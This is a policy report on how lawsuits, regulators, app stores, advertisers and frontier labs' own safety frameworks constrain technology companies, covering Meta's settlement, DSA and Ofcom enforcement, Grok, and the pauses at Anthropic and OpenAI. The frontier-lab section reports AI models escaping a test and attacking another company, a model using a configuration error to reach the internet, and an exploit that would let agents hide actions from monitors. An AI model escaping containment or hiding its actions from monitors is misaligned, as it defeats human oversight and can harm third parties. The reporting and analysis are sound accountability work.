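Investors reacted calmly. Meta's shares fell by half a percent after the New Mexico ruling, according to *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026), and rose by about 1.5% after the settlement. The rise doesn't prove that the settlement was cheap, because investors may have feared something worse. Meta had told the court that penalties could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that highly unlikely. Still, the settlement is more than 12 times the next biggest privacy settlement by a big technology company in four years, according to *Meta's $17.1 billion settlement will be over 12-times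 larger* (Hong, 2026).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the payouts "peanuts" and said he would continue his own case. New Mexico's result gives him some reason to hope for more, because its two awards total $942 million, or about $440 per resident, while the settling states are guaranteed about $42 per resident. But the settling states will get their money even if Meta wins its appeal in New Mexico, and their residents do not have to wait for that appeal to see changes to Meta's apps.

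### What the public learned, and what the auditor can see

Lawsuits also force companies to hand over documents. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states relied heavily on internal research and messages they obtained from Meta through discovery. A company may hesitate to reject a safeguard if it expects a jury to see its forecasts of lost users, like those Meta made for private accounts. It may also tell staff to stop writing such forecasts, which would leave less evidence for the next case.

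Under the settlement, the auditor takes the place of discovery and can examine Meta's data and internal documents and question its staff. Meta has to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the courts can enforce the terms. This gives the auditor more power over design than Meta's Oversight Board has. But the auditor may ask only for material relevant to those terms, so if Meta's safety staff propose a new protection and a manager rejects it to preserve engagement, the auditor might never find out.

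The public will see only summaries of the auditor's reports. Jeff Allen, co-founder of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of trust and safety workers, told Bansal and Hendrix that independent checking was important but that outsiders were unlikely to see the data. The audit does not cover the ban on misleading safety claims. A state can enforce that ban only if most members of a committee of up to six attorneys general agree.

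More documents may emerge from other trials. The settlement does not affect claims by individuals and school districts, hundreds of which are still before Gonzalez Rogers. Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled the first of them, brought by a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, before its June trial. The next trial is due in February 2027.

### Suits against AI companies

Section 230 is a weaker defence for an AI company, because a chatbot's answers are not another user's posts. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment when Megan Garcia sued it over her son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI settled before trial.

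States have also begun to sue. Florida has sued OpenAI, and in recent weeks Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok. Like the states that sued Meta, they will have to show what the companies themselves did. That may be easier when the company's model wrote the message or made the image. The cause of an injury will still be hard to prove, especially if the person was already ill before using a chatbot.

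A large judgment is also worth little against a company that cannot pay it, such as the bankrupt Character.AI. An early court order to change such a start-up's product could protect more people than a verdict years later.

The Meta settlement does little about this risk. It excludes chatbots from the products that can count as new competitors, so Meta's limits can become stricter without chatbots adopting any. A teenager who reaches the two-hour limit on Instagram could therefore spend the rest of the evening talking to a companion chatbot.

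## Have regulators, app stores and advertisers held the line?

The states took almost three years to reach a settlement with Meta after suing it, partly because they had to gather evidence of deception and harm that had already happened. A regulator can require a company to look for harm in advance, while an app store or an advertiser can stop doing business with it.

### How the European and British laws work

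The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month, or about 45 million people. These platforms include Facebook, TikTok and X. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates them and enforces the rules against them (Peers, 2026).

Each of these platforms must assess every year how its service could spread illegal content or harm its users, and then reduce those risks. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. The platform pays an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and approved researchers can ask for its data. The Commission can demand documents, order urgent interim measures and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, based on its 2025 revenue.

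The UK's Online Safety Act covers small services as well as large ones. Since March 2025, companies have had to assess the risk of illegal content on their services. Since July 2025, they have also had to assess the risks to children if children are likely to use the service. They must then take proportionate steps to protect people. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw or to have a site blocked, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can also commission an expert's report on a company, though the Act does not require a yearly outside audit.

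Neither law requires a company to get permission before a launch. The DSA comes closest by requiring an assessment beforehand, but the company writes it. The DSA does make it harder for a company to hide that it overrode its safety team. If it had applied in 2020, when Meta refused to make teenagers' accounts private, the Commission could have demanded the growth team's forecast and asked why Meta had rejected the safer setting.

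### What enforcement has changed

The quickest success under the DSA was against a feature designed to raise engagement. In April 2024 TikTok launched a scheme in France and Spain that gave people points, exchangeable for vouchers, for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok had not first sent the Commission a risk assessment. The Commission opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the scheme, and TikTok suspended it two days later. Cullen International (2024) reports that in August TikTok promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently, and the Commission closed the case. TikTok gave up little, because the scheme was new and ran in only two countries.

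Changing established products has taken much longer. The Commission began investigating X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstructing researchers who wanted data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the violations and gave it six months to carry it out under an independent audit, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). But a board of national regulators had judged the plan inadequate overall, MLex's *X’s action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports. If X meets the deadline, it will have corrected the violations about three years after the investigation began.

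In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. Temu had described the risks of online retail in general and had not properly examined whether its own recommendations promoted illegal goods, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan to fix this. The decision also matters to social media companies because the Commission treated a vague assessment as a serious breach in itself.

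Meta has avoided a DSA fine so far. On 30 November 2026, the Commission bound Meta to its promises about how people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. Reporting tools will be two clicks away instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to make the change.

Other cases challenge the design of the feed, which Meta's American settlement left largely unchanged. The Commission has issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026). A preliminary finding resembles a charge, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. None of the three platforms has yet had to change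 its feed as a result.

On 3 December the Commission issued another preliminary finding, that Meta had failed to protect people from scam advertisements, in a case opened in April 2024. The risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). If the Commission is right, Meta reported the same danger every year without doing enough about it, so compulsory assessments achieve little unless a regulator acts on them quickly.

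Ofcom has imposed more fines than the Commission but has collected little. By October 2026 it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee. Only two providers had paid, and their combined £135,000 was less than 2% of the total. Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety group, expects larger companies to pay more readily, but these cases don't test that because most of the services were small and based overseas.

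A company may change its product without paying a fine. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, and the site introduced age checks. X agreed in May, without being fined, to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. Its first quarterly figures met the targets, but meeting a target for speed doesn't show whether reviewers reach the right decision. Ofcom was still concerned about how X handled such material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

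### How quickly did officials act on Grok?

The scandal over Grok's sexualised images tested both laws in an emergency. People were complaining about the images by early January 2026, within two weeks of Elon Musk announcing the editing feature.

| Date in 2026 | Official action | Change by X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January | |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok | Limits Grok's image creation to paying users |
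| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Hours later, stops Grok's public account from editing real people into revealing clothes |
| 16 January | California orders xAI to stop making and distributing illegal images | |
| 26 January | The Commission opens an investigation | |
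| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation to illegal content | Has closed gaps in its age checks for pornography |

X met Ofcom's deadline for a reply, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. X imposed its first restriction three days after Ofcom's demand, before any of the three formal investigations in the table began. It imposed the second two days after Ofcom opened its investigation and hours after California did the same. The Commission opened its case after both restrictions were in place.

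The timing suggests that official pressure helped, but we can't tell its effect apart from that of the public outcry. *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, by Landers, Cuevas and Craig, reports that X also said it would block such images in places where the law prohibits them. This is better evidence that the law mattered, because X tied the safeguard to the places where it faced legal risk. The Philippines had also banned Grok by then. All three Asian governments restored access by early February, after receiving assurances about safeguards.

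The biggest gap was Grok's own app and website. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Ofcom had decided on 3 February that xAI fell outside its investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. British law therefore applied most clearly to Grok within X, which X restricted first. This can't fully explain the gap, since California was investigating xAI directly.

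By early December neither Ofcom nor the Commission had decided whether X broke the law, and California was not known to have announced a result. Ofcom's decision has taken this long partly because it must set out its evidence and give X a fair chance to respond before making a final decision. It also spent February and March testing Grok through its own accounts.

The European Commission is examining whether X sent it a risk report on Grok's new functions before deploying them, according to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). X may argue that Grok is a separate service, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either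 part of X or a related system, which the law also covers. The Commission could rule on whether X sent the report before it settles the harder question of whether X's safeguards were adequate.

Some critics want deadlines for removing such images. The United States and the UK now require platforms to remove them within 48 hours, but the EU has no fixed limit, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*. A deadline would have helped individual victims more than it slowed Grok, which at its peak posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day and could have posted 400,000 more in the 48 hours allowed for removing one. Shultz and colleagues also recommend acting earlier, against the tools themselves. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, too recently to have been tested.

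### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243 has applied to companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must publish their procedure for responding to suicidal users. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on disclosure and suicide, and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

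The three-hour reminder is a weak protection. Character.AI's active users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform, so many of them would never see the reminder. The rule on suicide is more useful because it applies from the first message. No court is known to have ruled against a company under either law.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began by ordering Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI in September 2025 to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The order was part of a study, which cannot itself end in a penalty, and the FTC is not known to have published the results. Seven weeks later Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, citing questions from regulators among its reasons. It was also facing several lawsuits, so the FTC deserves only part of the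 credit.

In 2026 the FTC moved from a study to an investigation that could lead to enforcement. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. A subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC has announced no penalty.

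### Apple's threat to remove Facebook

In October 2019, BBC journalists found people in the Gulf using Instagram and other apps to buy and sell domestic workers, some of whom had their passports taken. Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its App Store over the trade. The threat became public in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported it from documents Frances Haugen had copied.

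Facebook set up a round-the-clock working group and removed accounts and posts. According to one internal document, losing access to Apple's devices could have had "potentially severe consequences to the business". Facebook had known about the problem before the BBC and Apple raised it, according to another.

That answer makes this one of the clearest cases of outside pressure changing a company's priorities, though it doesn't show that a manager had earlier refused a particular safeguard to protect growth. Apple left both apps in its store. Two years later, the Associated Press searched for the Arabic word for "maids" and still found accounts listing women with their ages and prices. Facebook said it had fought human trafficking on its platform for many years and prohibited exploitation "in no uncertain terms".

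Apple could force an emergency response, but it had no inspectors to check what happened afterwards. It also can't easily threaten anything less than removing an app from its store. Removing Instagram would have punished hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the trade, so Apple was unlikely to do it over a partial failure.

### The advertiser boycotts of 2017 and 2020

In March 2017 The Times of London reported that YouTube was showing well-known brands' advertisements beside extremist videos. More than 250 advertisers, including the British government, AT&T and Johnson & Johnson, suspended spending. Within days, Google apologised and promised advertisers more control over where their advertisements appeared. In April it stopped running advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views. In January 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000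 hours of viewing in a year, and a version of that rule still applies.

The rule has lasted partly because it suits YouTube, which needs advertisers' trust. But it only affects who gets paid, and YouTube kept recommending borderline videos until 2019, when it demoted them after further criticism. Advertisers had mainly objected to their ads appearing beside extremist content, and moving the ads solved that problem without protecting viewers.

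The changes also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Small channels lost income because of their size, and some LGBTQ creators and news channels complained that YouTube's software had wrongly judged their videos unsuitable for advertising.

In June 2020 civil rights groups, including the NAACP and ADL, asked companies not to advertise on Facebook in July. More than 1,000 joined the boycott. On 26 June Facebook's shares fell 8% after Unilever said it would stop advertising there. The same day, Mark Zuckerberg announced a ban on advertisements that portrayed immigrants or ethnic groups as a threat, and promised to label rule-breaking posts that Facebook left up because they were newsworthy.

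Facebook's revenue still rose by 22% in the following quarter. Its 100 largest advertisers accounted for only 16% of revenue, so if all of them had stopped advertising for a month, it would have lost about 1.3% of a year's revenue. Millions of small businesses had no practical substitute for its advertising. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the boycotters would be back "soon enough", and most of them did return.

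Larger advertising losses don't guarantee a change in moderation either. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that X's advertising revenue had fallen by about half since he bought the company. X did not return to its earlier moderation rules, and in August 2024 it sued an advertising industry group, alleging an illegal boycott. The group closed its brand-safety alliance within days.

### Which kind of pressure works best?

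Companies made their fastest changes after threats, before anyone had imposed a penalty. TikTok suspended its rewards scheme in two days, X first restricted Grok three days after Ofcom's demand, and Facebook responded to Apple immediately. By contrast, the Commission took 19 months to fine Temu and two years to fine X. Companies probably give in quickly when they face an immediate loss and the feature is worth little to them. None of these threats made a company redesign its main feed.

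Apple had the most immediate power over Facebook, but regulators are better able to make changes last. The Commission can fine TikTok if it brings back its rewards scheme, and an auditor will check X's fixes. Advertisers can leave quickly, but they often lose interest once their own brands are safe. Griffiths suggested combining the speed of a threat with the permanence of a legal order by letting Ofcom require urgent temporary safeguards without first going to court.

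That power would carry the greatest risk of censorship, because Ofcom would use it before finishing an investigation. The US government already objects to European rules as censorship. In December 2025 it barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to support X's attempt to overturn its €120 million fine. The Commission replied that making such laws is the EU's "sovereign right" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Censorship is a weak objection to that fine, which concerned misleading checkmarks and access to information, but a stronger one to duties that could lead a nervous company to remove lawful posts.

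Compliance also burdens people who run or use much smaller services. Adults have to hand over a selfie or an identity document for age checks, and some sites have blocked British visitors. A volunteer who runs a cycling forum has to assess its risks under the same Act as Meta, although Ofcom expects less of small, low-risk services.

App stores and advertising companies also face political pressure. In 2025 the FTC allowed two advertising giants, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on the condition that they promise not to steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. That October, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after the Justice Department asked it to. Apple cited safety risks to the agents, while the app's developer said it was protected speech.

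## Have frontier labs' safety commitments held under commercial pressure?

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have published frontier safety frameworks, which specify the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require before the lab trains or releases a model. These frameworks give outsiders an unusual way to compare what the labs promised with what they later did. Anthropic withdrew its firmest promise in February 2026, citing competition as a reason. Since August, however, both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed models without a regulator ordering them to.

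### What the labs share with social media companies

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests into about a week and had sent invitations to the launch party before finishing them. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. The company also sets goals for its number of daily users, as it did in the "Code Orange" message of October 2025.

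In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, starting with American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence the chatbot's answers and that it would not optimise for the time users spend in ChatGPT. Like social media companies, OpenAI can now earn more when people who see advertisements stay longer, so the second promise runs against its financial interest. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned over the plan and, in the New York Times, compared it to Facebook's mistakes. Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements.

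Safety staff at OpenAI don't have the final word either. Under the 2025 version of the company's safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. A bank that uses Claude to write software has little need for flattery and will notice if the code fails. But labs usually charge business customers by the amount of text a model processes, so they still earn more from heavier use, and customers may want a model that refuses less or works longer without supervision. A lab also has to keep up with its rivals' models. In *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) writes that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026,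 to $6.7 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed because Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion.

The worst harms from frontier AI could be sudden and irreversible. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within three days, but no company can withdraw a model that thieves have copied. An A/B test also cannot measure the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Some dangers arise even before a model is released. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them finish the test. A launch gate could not have prevented the attack, because it applies only at release.

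Labs' leaders are also much more willing than Meta's to say that their products could be dangerous. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, and said that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make them worse (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Safety staff at such a company still have to convince a chief executive who already accepts that serious harm is possible that a delay is justified. A leader who thinks his rivals are less careful can use that belief to argue for going ahead.

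### OpenAI's promises before 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would study how to control AI systems smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Several people told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised share. In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for more powerful AI.

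Leike's resignation shows only what one person thought, and he left for a job at Anthropic, a competitor. The missing computing power is better evidence, because OpenAI had promised a specific share. That shortfall resembles Meta's refusals to give its well-being teams more staff, except that OpenAI had made its promise publicly.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI has not announced any use of this clause.

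The clause makes some sense for misuse. If a rival's chatbot already explains how to make a weapon, a criminal can use that one, and OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing. The clause makes much less sense for models that might cause harm on their own, because each careless developer adds to the risk. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 2%.

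Other labs have kept their promises unevenly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to be open about how they applied them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish its safety report until weeks later. TIME reported that 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google said it was meeting its commitments. During those weeks, people were using the model but outsiders could not examine the safety tests.

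### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

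The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that promise. It separates recommendations for the industry from Anthropic's own plans, and commits the company to publishing a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with outside review of some of them. TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider a delay if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company had published three further revisions by 26 May, according to its version list.

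Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended a more flexible policy over one that tied the company "to the mast". In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The commercial motive was therefore stated publicly and does not have to be inferred from leaked messages, as it does at Meta.

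The argument for the change is that a careful lab that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would put the lab at a disadvantage. Under the conditions TIME described, a lab in second place has no duty to delay, however dangerous its model is, and three labs could each believe that another was ahead, so that none would have to delay.

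The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Many also expect it to do nothing that would much interfere with its business plans, and some call all labs' safety commitments worthless. It is less clear that commercial pressure overrode Anthropic's safety staff. The company removed its rule on pausing before anyone could see whether it would comply, and nobody has produced evidence that safety staff objected as a group or that a particular model was about to trigger a pause.

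### Did OpenAI really pause training?

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning it might be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release. OpenAI therefore slowed work on Astra and halted internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

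Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed two further steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. Reports that OpenAI "paused a large training run" combine the two-week pause, which interrupted training already under way, with the hold on the largest run, which was still only planned.

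OpenAI said the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring took roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitored. But Liu reports that Altman told followers a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases. Some commentators suspected that a lab could use safety as an excuse for a training run that was going badly, which outsiders would find hard to disprove. That is less likely here because OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing attack on another company and gaps in its own monitoring.

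In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

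The slowdown of 7 August is good evidence that a written rule can affect a lab's behaviour, because OpenAI did what its framework required when investors wanted faster growth. The later pauses went beyond the framework, but they followed security failures that had put OpenAI under scrutiny. They are therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if its safety staff raised a concern unknown outside the company.

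### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast amount of text. He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

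Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It began an experiment meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

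The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the group's Lifland called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

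Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. A 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new model rather than just once. But during each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach dangerous levels. The waits would then total 84 days, and he called the offer hopelessly inadequate.

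These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up research. They also measure only how far the steps postpone dangerous AI, whereas Anthropic said the main purpose of the training delay was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work to protect the weights could prevent a theft even if it hardly changed when anyone built a dangerous model. To judge whether the delay served its purpose, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic improved and whether it would have waited longer if the work had gone badly.

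The delay shows that a company can hold back unilaterally despite competition, although the February explanation might suggest otherwise. But Anthropic chose how long the delay lasted and can choose differently next time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause, and says of the belief that AI can be built safely, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The 2023 policy had tied that decision to defined capabilities and protections, so outsiders had some way to tell when Anthropic should stop.

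### Who can stop a release?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors did not accuse him of releasing an unsafe model, but his return showed that employees and investors can force a board with full legal authority to reverse its decision.

OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025 and agreed to terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee its nonprofit parent. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require the company to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist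 Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. OpenAI would find these terms harder to abandon than a policy on its website, because it agreed to them with public officials.

The Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever blocked a release, and he declined to say, citing confidentiality. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and no public account credits the committee with that decision. The committee may have influenced it privately, and if so, OpenAI could make the committee more credible by saying so.

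Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 let the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model, but required them to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. They elect a majority of the board, so they could install directors who would replace a reckless chief executive, but they do not approve individual models.

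The trust shares influence over Anthropic with the founders. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg* (2026) that, under Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a holding company. They keep the vote even if they give away most of their wealth, and lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

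This structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who might object to a six-week delay, but those shareholders also could not force a delay if the founders wanted to hurry. Zuckerberg has similar voting control at Meta but no counterpart to the trust, so Anthropic's arrangement is the stronger check in principle. Nobody has publicly reported the trust, or directors it elected, blocking a release.

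### What the law requires of frontier developers

Governments have turned parts of the labs' voluntary frameworks into law. GovAI notes that these frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
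| **Safety duties** | Publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model | Broadly the same | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure |
| **Serious incidents** | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| **Power to stop a release** | None specified | None specified | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
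| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The strictest duties in California and New York fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under California's SB 53, such a developer must follow its published framework, but it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for SB 53, so it can make promises in its voluntary policy that are not enforceable under the law. A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, since Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

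New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban. The EU has the strongest powers of the three, but the Commission has not publicly used them to withdraw a frontier model. It may hesitate to remove a product that many European businesses rely on, as Apple hesitated to remove Instagram.

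### What the 2026 proposals would add

In his November essay, Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in each lab with access similar to employees'. The law would also make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and would let the government block risky training. None of the three existing laws requires such a wait.

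Embedded evaluators would help most with hidden overrides. The auditor in Meta's settlement checks whether Meta follows a fixed list of terms, but an evaluator inside a lab might see a safety team recommend a delay and a manager refuse it. How much evaluators help depends on who chooses them and whether they may report what they see. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some, and Amodei says that a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

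Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. That is a longer delay than Anthropic's 14 days would achieve, but shorter than Amodei hopes to gain from pacing as a whole. He wrote in September that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

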